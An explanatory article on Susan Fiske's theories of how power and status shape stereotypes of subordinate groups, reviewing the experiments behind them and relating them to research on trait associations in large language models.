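# Fiske's theory of stereotypes about subordinate groups and trait associations in language models

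## Stereotypes, subordinate groups and language models

Fiske's theory of stereotypes about subordinate groups is a social-psychological account of why people with power over others tend to stereotype them, and why the traits people attribute to a group follow from its place in society. Susan Fiske and her colleagues developed it from the early 1990s onward through experiments and surveys. Researchers have since found many similar links between groups and traits in large language models, which learn from very large amounts of human writing and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike a list of the biases found in a model, Fiske's work gives reasons to expect particular traits to be associated with particular groups.

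### Basic terms

A stereotype is a belief that members of a social group share certain traits. In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish stereotypes from prejudice and discrimination. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025) do so in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of attempts to find stereotypes in text by computer. They treat a stereotype as a belief, prejudice as a negative feeling about a group, and discrimination as conduct that puts its members at a disadvantage. For example, a manager who believes that older employees cannot learn new software holds a stereotype, and leaving those employees off the training course would be discrimination.

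In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count positive and neutral generalizations as stereotypes, along with insulting ones, and include the "model minority" among their examples. Some work on machine learning uses a narrower definition. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots, follows earlier authors in reserving the word for traits that people associate with a group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. Under that definition, stereotypes necessarily help to keep groups in their existing social positions, a claim that Fiske tried to establish with evidence. The broader definition is therefore more useful for discussing her theories.

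A trait association is a link, in a mind, a text or a model, between a group and a trait such as "friendly" or "lazy". The term implies less than "stereotype" does because it doesn't require anyone to believe the link. A novel in which all the grandmothers are kind and forgetful contains a trait association whatever its author believes. This makes the term useful for language models, since it is doubtful whether they believe anything.

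Many people think of older people, for example, as kind but not very capable. *This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005) describes surveys in which Americans rated 24 social groups on traits such as "friendly" and "sincere", and "capable" and "intelligent". On a scale of 1 to 5, elderly people scored 3.78 for the friendly traits, above nearly every other group, and 2.63 for the capable ones, below most groups. Students in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan and South Korea gave much the same pattern of ratings.

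The belief also affects how people interpret memory lapses. In earlier experiments that Cuddy and colleagues review, people tended to attribute a lapse to failing intellect in an older adult but to lack of attention or effort in a younger one. Yet several studies have found that older employees are at least as competent at work as younger ones.

A dominant group has more power and status than other groups in a society, and a subordinate group has less. Power, in Fiske's sense, is control over what happens to another person. Status is closer to respect. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis at Columbia University, defines it as a position in a social hierarchy that results from accumulated esteem, honor and respect. People with more power usually have more status too, but not always. For example, a parking inspector can fine a surgeon, and so has some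 power over them, but has less status in most people's eyes.

Whether a group is dominant depends on the society and on the comparison. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) treats the middle class, Whites and Christians as reference groups against which people in the United States measure others, and gives elderly people as an example of a subordinate group. Since there are hierarchies of race, gender, age, class, religion and disability, the same person can belong to a dominant group in one and a subordinate group in another.

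### Susan Fiske's two theories

Susan Fiske, born in 1952, is an American social psychologist who taught at Princeton University until she retired in 2023. Much of her work concerns social cognition, the way people notice, remember and judge others. She gave expert evidence in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, a sex discrimination case that went to the US Supreme Court.

Two of Fiske's theories matter most here. In *Controlling other people*, Fiske (1993) proposed that power encourages stereotyping because powerful people attend less to those below them than those people attend to them, and that stereotyping helps to maintain the difference in power. In the stereotype content model of 2002, a group's perceived status predicts how competent people think it is, and its perceived competition with others predicts how cold they think it is.

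The 1993 theory describes a process that would apply to a powerful person's view of almost any subordinate. The 2002 theory predicts the content of a group's stereotype from the group's perceived status and competitiveness, which makes it specific enough to be wrong about a particular group. It fits older people, since respondents in the surveys that Cuddy and colleagues describe rated them low on status and fairly low on competitiveness, as the theory would predict for a group seen as "kind but incapable".

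### How a language model is made

Developers begin with a training corpus, the text from which the model learns, and most of it comes from the web. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many of the people who wrote this text do not know that developers have used it. They also note that developers' choices at this stage, such as which pages are good enough to keep, can carry the developers' own values into the model.

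The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce the average of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over the whole corpus, where wₜ is the word the writer used after w₁, …, wₜ₋₁. A word to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the total (using natural logarithms), and a word to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so the worst predictions affect the adjustments most. To write something, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats.

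This training procedure does not distinguish the rules of English from the habits of the people who write it. If writers follow "my elderly neighbor is" with "sweet" more often than with "ambitious", a model will predict the corpus better by giving "sweet" the higher probability. Training will therefore move the model towards that association, just as it moves the model towards correct grammar.

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it appears, so words from similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can treat these lists as positions in space and measure how close the name of a group is to the name of a trait. Some of the first evidence of stereotypes in language technology came from small systems that only produced embeddings. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that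 one such system encoded the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", and that Caliskan and colleagues found associations about as strong as those psychologists measure in people.

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question as readily as answer it. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and teaches it what to avoid saying. Developers show the model examples of good answers, pay people to rank alternative answers, and train it towards the ones they prefer. The people ranking the answers have limited influence over which values should count because, as Ziems and colleagues observe, a project manager or a client often decides this.

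Researchers disagree about how far post-training removes trait associations. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 56 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Almost all of the models without post-training wrote favorably about "us" and unfavorably about "them", but only some of the post-trained models did. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue instead that post-training teaches a model to give the unbiased answer when someone asks directly, but that the association can still influence its decisions when nobody mentions the group. Their paper is a commentary that calls for regulation and draws on other people's experiments, so it should carry less weight than the experiments themselves. Still, measuring what a model states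 about a group is different from measuring how it uses information about a member of that group.

### Representational harm

Researchers who study unfairness in language models usually divide the harms into two kinds. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) defines allocative harms as those that concern the distribution of resources and opportunities, and representational harms as those that concern a group's standing in society. If a recruitment tool marks down a 60-year-old engineer because of her age, the harm is allocative, since she may not get the job. If a chatbot asked for stories about grandparents always makes them sweet and confused, the harm is representational, since the stories portray older people as less able than others. The same trait association could cause both harms.

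Corvi and colleagues define representational harm more exactly, using speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language that separates the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects in the world. They classify representational harm as an effect, which occurs when a system's output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. A hierarchy is an arrangement that gives some individuals or groups more power, status, privileges, resources and opportunities than others. Stereotyping can help to entrench a harmful hierarchy, as can demeaning a group or erasing it, which means failing to recognize differences that matter socially.

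Under this test, a compliment can be harmful because of its effect on a hierarchy. For example, "Older people are so sweet" may do harm if it comes with the assumption that someone else should make their decisions. This is close to Fiske's view of flattering stereotypes, which makes the two literatures easier to connect.

However, Corvi and colleagues' definition has a weak point. They hold that the entrenchment happens when the system produces the output, before anyone's beliefs have changed. That is hard to accept for a single sentence that one person reads and forgets, but more plausible for a pattern that recurs across millions of conversations. Researchers can check whether such a pattern exists and whether it changes readers' beliefs, which Corvi and colleagues treat as a further effect.

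### Three questions about language models

Fiske developed her theories to explain people. Applying them to language models raises three separate questions:

- Does the text on which developers train models contain the traits that the theory predicts for each group?
- Do the models reproduce those traits in what they write and decide?
- Do the models also reproduce the process by which people form stereotypes?

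A language model does not necessarily reproduce the associations in its training corpus. Post-training might suppress an association that is plain in the corpus. A model might also exaggerate one, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models typically do, with effects larger than those in the training data or in the people who produced it. If so, a study of the corpus alone would understate how strongly models stereotype.

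The question about process is the hardest, because Fiske's explanations refer to motives and circumstances that a language model lacks. People in dominant groups benefit from believing that those below them are pleasant but incapable, since the belief makes the hierarchy look fair. A model has no status to defend, no rivals for its job and no need to feel that it deserves its position. Even if models and people assigned exactly the same traits to groups, this would therefore show only that their stereotypes match in content. The most likely explanation would be that the people who wrote the training text had the motives and the model learned from what they wrote. Savcisens (2025) is suitably careful about this in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, which describes "us versus them" patterns that models probably picked up from biased training data and says in its title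 only that they act "as if" they belonged to a group.

Models can nevertheless behave according to a rank they are assigned. Barkett had two copies of the same small model rate movie reviews, then told one it was a senior expert and the other it was a junior trainee, and let each reconsider after seeing the other's rating. The "junior" copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the "senior" copy in 24%. When Barkett gave the senior title to the weaker of two different models, the effect disappeared and both deferred about 75% of the time. The thesis discusses a danger of "status-seeking" models, but the experiment measured only deference and gives no evidence that models seek status.

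There is more direct evidence that models can show a human-looking bias without the cause it has in people. In four studies of economic choices, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave models reports of what other people had done. The models tended to follow the crowd even when the reports clearly contained no information about those people's preferences, which removes the usual reason for following them. Because the studies did not test stereotypes, they show only that such mimicry is possible.

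Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested stereotypes by asking people and two models to say what they saw in abstract art and inkblots, and then to predict what members of various groups would see. People's predictions exaggerated slight tendencies already present in their own answers. The models' predictions differed far more sharply between groups and bore little relation to how members of those groups had responded. This suggests that a different process produced the models' predictions, at least in these two models, which were small and are now old. Several of the groups, such as morning people and night people, have no obvious place in a hierarchy, so the result bears only indirectly on Fiske's account of subordinate groups.

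Even in people, stereotypes may form without a status motive. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argue that sensible trial and error can produce false beliefs about groups. Someone who has a good first experience with one group may keep going back to it and never find out that the others are just as good. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a similar task, using invented groups with no real differences between them. The models developed biases and assigned tasks less fairly than human participants did. They could not have copied those particular biases from the corpus, because the groups were new. Fiske's account of powerful people defending their position does not explain the biases either, because a model has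 no position to protect.

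## How power makes people stereotype those below them

Fiske's 1993 argument is mainly about attention. People have a limited amount of it and give much of it to whoever can affect what happens to them. An assistant whose boss decides her pay and hours has good reason to learn when he is in a bad mood, which mistakes he forgives and how he likes things done. He gains much less from studying her, so after a year he may still think of her as "the young woman at the front desk" and fill in the rest from a stereotype, even if she has come to know him well as an individual.

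### Why powerful people pay less attention

Fiske's simplest explanation is that powerful people do not need to pay attention to their subordinates, because subordinates do not control what happens to the powerful. For example, an assistant may lose her job if she misjudges her boss, who can usually misjudge her without losing his.

Many powerful people also cannot pay close attention to their subordinates because they have too much to keep track of. Overbeck and Park (2001) note in *When Power Does Not Corrupt* that a boss probably has many employees, while each employee probably has only one boss. Stereotyping saves effort. For example, a manager who believes that young employees are unreliable does not have to find out which of her thirty employees actually are unreliable.

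Some powerful people may not want to pay attention to their subordinates because they have a strong need to dominate others. In their summary of the theory, Overbeck and Park add that such people may also seek out powerful jobs, which would make them more common among managers than in the general population.

These reasons suggest different remedies. If a manager is overloaded, giving her fewer employees would help, but it would not make her depend on them. Linking her bonus to their performance would give her a reason to get to know them, but not more time to do so. Neither change would do much about a manager who enjoys dominating people.

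The theory also predicts that because subordinates study the people above them, they form complex impressions of those people that may not follow a stereotype.

### From category to individual

The argument draws on the continuum model of impression formation, which Fiske and Steven Neuberg published in 1990. At one end, people judge someone entirely by category, such as "old" or "Hispanic". At the other end, they form an impression from what that person says and does, which psychologists call individuation.

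According to the model, people start at the category end because noticing someone's age, sex or race takes almost no effort. Suppose a manager meets Ruth, a new analyst aged 63. He stops at "older woman" unless she matters to him. If she does, he considers what else he knows about her and keeps the category as long as the facts roughly fit it. If he learns that she writes software for fun, he may try a narrower category, such as "computer enthusiast". He puts together an impression from the separate facts only if no category fits. Each step takes more attention than the one before, so an inattentive person tends to stay near the category end.

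People are more likely to individuate someone they depend on. Erber and Fiske found in 1984 that people whose outcomes depended on a partner paid more attention to information that contradicted their expectations of that partner. Having to justify a judgment to somebody else or being told to be accurate can have a similar effect.

People with power over others depend less on them but are not necessarily less accountable. A head teacher controls what happens to the teaching staff but still has to defend her decisions to governors and parents. The continuum model therefore gives some reason to expect powerful people in certain jobs to pay close attention to their subordinates, and later critics of Fiske found that they do.

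Overbeck and Park note that researchers disagree about the continuum itself, specifically whether using a stereotype rules out individuation. A physics teacher could know every pupil's strengths and weaknesses and still believe that girls have less talent for the subject. If people can do both, evidence that powerful people know their subordinates well would not show that they avoid stereotyping them.

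### Stereotyping by default and by design

Seven years after Fiske's article, Goodwin, Gubin and colleagues, including Fiske, divided the effect of power into two processes in *Power Can Bias Impression Processes* (2000). In stereotyping by default, powerful people overlook information that does not fit the stereotype, which the researchers attributed to not depending on the other person. In stereotyping by design, they pay extra attention to information that does fit, which the researchers attributed to having control over that person.

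Suppose a recruiter is reading the file of a 60-year-old applicant who taught herself a programming language last year and prefers printed documents to screens. A recruiter who stereotypes by default skims past the programming language, which contradicts the stereotype of older people, while one who stereotypes by design spends longer on the preference for printed documents, which fits it. Researchers can therefore try to tell the two habits apart by measuring how long people spend reading each kind of information.

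Goodwin and colleagues first had participants read the files of high school students applying for internships. Some participants had a 30% say in the decision and the others had none. According to Overbeck and Park, two of the files contained information that fitted a stereotype of Hispanic people. Participants with a say paid more attention to this information than those without one. Neither group depended on the applicants, so Goodwin and colleagues took this as evidence of stereotyping by design. Laziness alone would not explain why participants with a say spent longer on the stereotypic information.

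In another study, Goodwin and colleagues measured how dominant each participant's personality was instead of giving participants control. Dominant people showed the same pattern as participants who had a say over internships. This supports Fiske's suggestion that some people bring the habit with them to a powerful job. However, people who differ in dominance also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

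Neither of these studies could separate stereotyping by default from stereotyping by design, because neither varied dependence. Goodwin and colleagues therefore ran a role-play in which they varied control and dependence independently. A surgeon, for example, has control over a theatre nurse but also needs the nurse's help, while someone else might have neither control over the nurse nor any need of help. If the theory is right, removing dependence should reduce attention to information that contradicts the stereotype, and adding control should increase attention to information that confirms it. Goodwin and colleagues took the results as support for both processes.

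Their last study measured judgments instead of reading times. Participants first rated how much they liked various college majors and traits. They then learned the majors and traits of four people, who would either have power over them or be under their power. Among powerless participants, liking for a person's traits predicted liking for the person much better than liking for the major did. Among powerful participants, the two predicted it equally well. Powerful participants thus gave relatively more weight to the category, a person's major, and less to individual traits than powerless participants did.

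The four studies support the theory less strongly than their agreement suggests. They mainly measured how long participants spent reading, and a recruiter who spends longer on a stereotypic detail may still judge the applicant fairly. The study of liking did test judgments, but its categories were college majors, and chemistry students, for example, are not really a subordinate group.

Reading time is also hard to interpret. Overbeck and Park point out that someone who reads a fact for longer will not necessarily remember it better or accept it without question. A recruiter might spend longer reading "prefers printed documents" because she suspects it is irrelevant.

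### When power makes people more attentive

Overbeck and Park challenged Fiske's account most directly. They thought it odd to expect bosses to ignore their employees, since a boss who knows nothing about them will probably do the job badly. They had students exchange e-mails and then tested what the students knew about one another, rather than timing people as they read files.

In their first experiment, 82 students played either a professor or a student. Each received 12 e-mails from four people in the opposite role, all of them characters the researchers had scripted. One character was irresponsible, one rigid, one competent and one unintelligent. Every e-mail contained one fact that was relevant to the request and one that was not. For example, one character had left an assignment until the last minute (relevant) and had once played on the amateur golf circuit (irrelevant). The professors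 decided whether to grant requests, and the students had to accept those decisions.

The professors knew more about the students than the students knew about them, the opposite of what Fiske's theory predicts. On average, the professors remembered 5.76 of the 12 relevant facts and the students 1.59. When Overbeck and Park showed participants each relevant fact and asked who had supplied it, the professors got 8.48 right and the students 4.68. The professors were also better at recognizing the four personalities and rated the characters as less alike.

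Overbeck and Park repeated the experiment with judges and attorneys, and the judges remembered about twice as many relevant facts as the attorneys (5.34 against 2.55). They changed the design to address two other explanations for why the professors had remembered more. Undergraduates may have found it more exciting to play a professor, so the new roles were ones that none of the participants had ever held. The professors may also have remembered more because they needed the facts to make decisions, so the attorneys had to summarize each reply and plan what to do next.

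A third experiment more closely resembled an ordinary management job. Besides the e-mails, participants received memos about running the court, for instance on how to handle the retirement of a family court judge. The judges had to decide these matters, while the attorneys only had to understand the decisions. Most of the judges' advantage disappeared. They still remembered more of the relevant facts in the e-mails (4.65 out of 6, versus 3.56 for the attorneys), but were no better at remembering who had supplied which fact. They were also worse than the attorneys at noticing which characters resembled each other.

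This partly supports Fiske's claim that powerful people have too much to attend to. However, Overbeck and Park also kept participants busy by having them rehearse digits, which had nothing to do with their roles, and the powerful participants still had their advantage. So the kind of extra work seems to matter. Managers may lose sight of individual employees when the organization gives them other duties they consider important, not simply when they are busy.

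The court experiment also gives a reason to distrust reading times. The judges spent about 231 seconds on each e-mail, including the time they took to write, and the attorneys spent about 562, yet the judges remembered more. The times alone would have suggested that the judges were neglecting the attorneys.

Overbeck and Park's experiments do not refute Fiske, because none of the scripted characters belonged to a stereotyped group. The experiments show that powerful people can pay close attention to subordinates, but not that they would set aside a stereotype they held. Having power in the experiments also meant answering people's requests, which gives a person a reason to read carefully and a sense of responsibility. In a pilot study, participants felt more responsible for the people under them if Overbeck and Park had put more emphasis on the participants' power.

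### Which kind of power?

The two sets of results may differ because they involve different kinds of power. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, observes that Fiske's model assumes that bosses do not depend on their subordinates, whereas in many organizations a boss's pay depends directly on how well subordinates perform. Psychologists have tended to study the extreme case, in which one person depends completely on someone who does not depend on them at all. This makes the effects of power easier to isolate, but most office relationships are less one-sided than that between a border guard and an asylum seeker, which is closer to the extreme case.

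The source of a person's power may also matter. Overbeck cites a 1972 experiment in which David Kipnis compared supervisors who could reward and punish workers with supervisors who had only the authority of their position. Those who could reward and punish used harsher tactics, thought less of their workers and showed less interest in knowing them as people, which fits Fiske's account well.

Fiske's theory fits some of her examples less well. She illustrated it with two lawsuits. In one, a female welder sued Jacksonville Shipyards over a workplace that was hostile and degrading to women. Overbeck and Park accept this as a case of men seeing a category instead of a person. In the other, *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, an accounting firm's managers objected that Ann Hopkins was not feminine enough. Overbeck and Park argue that these managers knew what Hopkins was like and disliked it because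 it didn't match their idea of a woman. That seems right, and it means closer attention would not have helped her.

Other researchers have distinguished social power, which is influence over other people, from personal power, which is freedom from other people's influence. A landlord with forty tenants has social power, and someone who inherits enough money never to work again has personal power. *The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions* (Lai, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with 113 students in which personal power led to more stereotyping of a woman in a short story than social power did. The explanation was that people with social power, unlike those with personal power, still have to deal with others.

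That solution has not held up well. Lai reports that when other researchers repeated the experiment with 295 people, the effects were considerably smaller, and neither kind of power differed significantly from the control condition. In Lai's own study, 377 people rated either the poor or the rich. The poor's lead in warmth was larger among people who reported more personal power, and the rich's lead in competence was larger among those who reported more social power. Because Lai asked people about their power instead of assigning it, the study can't show that power caused either difference.

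### Later evidence

The best support for Fiske from outside the laboratory is *Power Can Increase Stereotyping* (Guinote and Phillips, 2010), a study of hotel managers and their subordinates. Participants received information about a job candidate, some of which fitted a stereotype and some of which did not. The subordinates paid more attention than the managers to the information about the individual. When the candidate belonged to another group, only the managers' judgments of the candidate's suitability depended on whether the job matched the stereotype. The managers and subordinates therefore differed in their judgments as well as their attention. The study's weakness is that the managers were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so they may have differed from their staff in age, experience or temperament before they had any power.

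Whether power increases or reduces stereotyping may depend on a person's temperament. In *Power boosts reliance on preferred processing styles*, Kossowska, Guinote and Strojny (2016) proposed that power frees people to think the way they already prefer. They measured each participant's need for closure, a preference for quick and definite answers over ambiguity. Some participants then wrote about a time when they had power over someone, and others about what they had done the day before. Finally, everyone rated how well traits including "lazy", "dishonest" and "friendly" described typical Roma people.

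On average, remembering power made almost no difference to how negative the stereotype was, because it increased stereotyping among people with a high need for closure and reduced it among people with a low one. Kossowska and colleagues found similar patterns in two other experiments and in a meta-analysis. If the effect of power depends on need for closure, that would explain why earlier studies disagreed, but the evidence is thin. Only 42 participants in the stereotyping experiment completed the ratings (ten others received questionnaires with missing pages), and samples that small often produce interactions that don't replicate.

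Some psychologists have made the broader claim that power makes people worse at seeing things from other people's point of view. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky et al., 2006), participants drew the letter E on their own foreheads. Those primed to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

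Later attempts to replicate this kind of work have mostly failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tested people in person and online in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample trended in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data are consistent with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

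FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the large collaborative project Many Labs 3 also found no evidence that power affects perspective taking. Another entry, *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, covers a related study of empathy. When Cummins repeated that study in 2025 with 265 people, those in the powerful and powerless conditions did not differ significantly.

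These failures count against the idea that merely feeling powerful makes people self-absorbed. They count less against Fiske's theory, which is about people who actually control what happens to someone and do not depend on that person in return. Neither drawing a letter on one's forehead nor remembering a time when one was in charge involves such control or dependence.

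## How status and competition decide which traits a group is given

An inattentive manager of a 63-year-old analyst is more likely to think of her as kind and a little slow than as sharp and ruthless. The stereotype content model is an attempt to explain why.

In 1933 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave a hundred college students a checklist of traits and asked which were typical of various ethnic and national groups. The students agreed with one another more than their contact with these groups could explain, so Katz and Braly concluded that they were largely repeating a public attitude. Researchers at Princeton repeated the study about every twenty years. Fiske and colleagues point out that the stereotypes became mostly more favorable and less uniform over time, but the researchers found no principle that explained which traits each group was given.

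Around 1950, researchers were already finding that Americans saw Jews as competent but not warm, and Black people as warm but not competent. These findings did not quite fit another assumption most theorists made, that prejudice was simply dislike and so could not show in a flattering stereotype.

### Intentions and ability

According to the model, people want to know whether a stranger or an unfamiliar group means well (warmth) and whether they can act on those intentions (competence).

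*Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) describes earlier research on individuals that had found similar dimensions. In a 1968 study, students sorted 64 traits by which were likely to occur in the same person. Two scales accounted for most of the sorting, one from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. The two also affect each other's meaning. For example, people tend to think of an intelligent person as wise if that person is warm, but as sly if that person is cold.

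In 2002, Fiske and her colleagues took the new step of predicting a group's ratings from its perceived place in society. They expected high-status groups to be seen as competent, because people tend to explain others' positions by their traits and like to believe that people get what they deserve. People would then assume from their jobs that a surgeon is more able than a cleaner. The prediction could have failed if people had instead thought that the rich were stupid and had inherited their money or cheated to get it.

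Competition should make a group look cold, because a group whose goals conflict with one's own seems to have bad intentions. Fiske and colleagues count any group that seems to take resources from everyone else as a competitor, so people can see welfare recipients as competitors even though few envy their position.

### Why a subordinate group gets warmth without competence

People should see a low-status group that does not compete as warm but incompetent. Fiske and colleagues argue that seeming incompetent makes the group's low status look deserved. They argue that seeming warm makes that status easier to accept, because being called warm is pleasant and warmth implies deferring to others. For example, a family might praise a housewife for her kindness but never ask her opinion about money.

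Modern politeness also cannot explain the combination of warmth and low competence, because defenders of slavery and colonialism already described the people they ruled as warm, simple folk who needed guidance.

This part of the theory is harder to test than the rest. A survey can show that people see low-status, uncompetitive groups as warm and incompetent, but not that they do so because the stereotype keeps those groups compliant.

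The other mixed stereotype, competent but cold, is applied to high-status groups that compete. Their supposed competence explains their success, which protects the idea that society rewards merit, and their supposed coldness justifies resenting them. Low-status groups that seem to drain resources are seen as neither competent nor warm. People attribute both traits mainly to their own groups and to those that society treats as the standard, such as the middle class.

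Each combination should also produce its own emotion: pity, envy, contempt or admiration. (Later work added behaviors, such as helping a pitied group while leaving its members out.) Two samples of Massachusetts students rated the same groups, one on traits and the other on emotions, with these results on scales of 1 to 5:

| Combination | Groups | Competence | Warmth | Strongest emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
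| Warm, not competent | Elderly people, disabled people, people with intellectual disabilities | 2.28 | 3.73 | Pity (3.66) |
| Competent, not warm | Rich people, professionals, educated people, men, Asians, Jews | 4.29 | 3.23 | Admiration (2.82), envy (2.58) |
| Neither | Poor people, homeless people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | Pity (3.39), contempt (2.50) |
| Both | Middle-class people, Christians, Whites, students, women | 3.78 | 3.79 | Admiration (2.72) |

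The emotions fitted the predictions fairly well. The main surprise was that the poor drew more pity than contempt, although they drew far more contempt than any other cluster. The sample was small and unbalanced, with 50 women and 5 men.

### How Fiske and colleagues tested the model

Researchers who choose the groups themselves can easily choose ones that fit their theory, so Fiske and colleagues asked 31 people in Massachusetts to list the types of people that society sorts into groups. Black people appeared on 74% of the lists, elderly people on 29% and housewives on 3%. Study 1 used 23 groups, but only 14 came directly from these lists. The researchers added the other nine, some for theoretical reasons. Study 2 was stricter and used 25 groups that new pilot samples had nominated.

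In Study 1, 73 students and 38 other adults rated each group from 1 to 5. They rated its competence (competent, confident, independent, competitive and intelligent) and its warmth (tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere). They rated its status by how prestigious its jobs were, how economically successful its members had been and how well educated they were. They rated competition using statements such as that resources going to the group would probably take resources away from "people like me".

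The instructions told participants to report "how you think they are viewed by others" rather than their own opinions of the groups, partly to stop them from giving polite answers. The ratings therefore describe the views that people believe their society holds, whether or not they share them. White women, White men and members of minorities gave much the same ratings, differing on only 8% of 280 comparisons. Views that widely known should also appear in newspapers, novels and web pages, and researchers have since tested Fiske's model on language models too.

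The competition items departed from this approach because the phrase "people like me" invites participants to think of their own interests. Fiske and colleagues acknowledged that they might have phrased those items differently.

The four studies used nine samples. In Study 3, five samples, ranging from Colorado undergraduates to residents of a Chicago retirement home, answered a short questionnaire about six groups.

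To sort the groups into clusters, the researchers treated each group's average competence and warmth as a point on a graph. The first analysis started with each group as its own cluster and merged the most similar clusters step by step. A sudden jump in the distance between merged clusters suggested that the merging had gone too far, so the researchers used the number of clusters just before the jump, which was four in Study 1 and five in Study 2. A second analysis, k-means, then assigned each group to the cluster with the nearest center. In Study 1, 16 of the 23 groups stayed with the same other groups across samples and different numbers of clusters.

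Elderly people in Study 3 show how this works. Their averages were 3.02 for competence and 4.15 for warmth. The analysis found three clusters, with these centers:

- Rich people, feminists and Black professionals: 3.93 for competence and 2.83 for warmth
- Elderly people and housewives: 2.94 and 4.00
- Welfare recipients: 1.86 and 2.42

The distance from elderly people to the second center is √((3.02 − 2.94)² + (4.15 − 4.00)²), or about 0.17, compared with about 1.60 to the first center and about 2.08 to the third. Elderly people therefore clearly belong in the warm but incompetent cluster.

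However, participants in Study 3 rated elderly people's competence at 3.02, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. That is much lower than the 4.34 they gave the rich, but it is not a rating of incompetent. "Cold" is relative too, since the "competent, not warm" groups in Study 2 scored 3.23 for warmth, slightly above the midpoint. Fiske and colleagues reply that these groups were rated significantly less warm than the warm groups in every test. That supports the ranking, but saying "Americans see professionals as cold" would still be an exaggeration.

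### How well status and competition predict the traits

In Study 1, status predicted competence almost perfectly across the 23 groups, with correlations of .98 among students and .97 among other adults. Competition predicted lower warmth, but less strongly, with correlations of −.68 and −.53.

These figures come from each group's average rating, which smooths out disagreements between participants. When the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each participant, the average for status and competence fell to .83 among students and .64 among other adults. For competition and warmth, the averages were only −.22 and −.11, and about a quarter of participants showed the opposite pattern. Tiredness may have contributed to the weaker correlations, since each person gave 598 ratings. In Study 2, where participants rated only half the groups, the averages were .88 and −.31.

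The correlation of .98 between status and competence may mean that the researchers measured the same thing twice. Calling a group "well educated" (status) is close to calling it "intelligent" (competence). Study 2 dropped the question about education, and the correlation was again .98. This makes the overlap in wording a less likely explanation, but people may also treat a prestigious job as evidence of ability, which would still make status and competence hard to separate.

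The surveys also cannot show that status causes the stereotype, because a group's perceived traits might instead determine its position. *Measuring Subtle Bias*, a set of lecture slides by Fiske, describes experiments that address this. Princeton students played a game with a partner, either as a team or with the winner taking everything, and the researchers also varied the partner's status. Cooperation made the partner seem warmer, and status made the partner seem more competent. These results support the prediction that status and competition shape perceived traits, although judging one partner in a game differs from judging a whole group.

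Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, note that Americans in the mid-19th century saw Chinese railroad workers as neither especially competent nor especially trustworthy. In the 20th century, new Chinese migrants became known as entrepreneurs and technical experts, and Americans saw them as highly competent but still not warm. The stereotype changed along with the group's status, as the model predicts. But the later migrants were also different people with different skills, so status alone may not explain the change.

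### The groups in the middle

Study 2 also produced a fifth cluster, which is missing from the table because it fits none of the four combinations. It contained Black people, Hispanics, Native Americans, Muslims, gay men, blue-collar workers and young people, and averaged 3.16 for competence and 3.14 for warmth. Leaving this cluster unexplained is a serious gap, because several of these groups are among those a theory of subordinate groups most needs to explain.

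Fiske and colleagues suggest that people hold opposite stereotypes of different subgroups within a group, and that these cancel out when averaged. Study 1 supports this for Black people. Black professionals clustered with rich people, while poor Black people clustered with poor White people and welfare recipients. For the other groups, the researchers could not tell whether people had opposite stereotypes, disagreed with one another or had no clear stereotype.

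The model's two numbers cannot capture everything in a stereotype. Poor Black and poor White people had nearly the same position on the graph, but that does not mean that Americans hold the same stereotype of both. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick accept that stereotypes also include ideas specific to a group, such as the idea that Black people are "rhythmic".

### Other countries

By 2007, researchers had applied the model in 19 nations. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick report that people in all of them saw the poor as neither nice nor smart, the rich as smart but not nice, and older people as nice but not smart. The one exception to the general pattern was that participants in Asian samples rated their own society's favored groups neutrally, which the researchers attributed to norms of modesty. These participants still held the other three kinds of stereotype, so looking down on other groups does not seem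 to require openly praising one's own.

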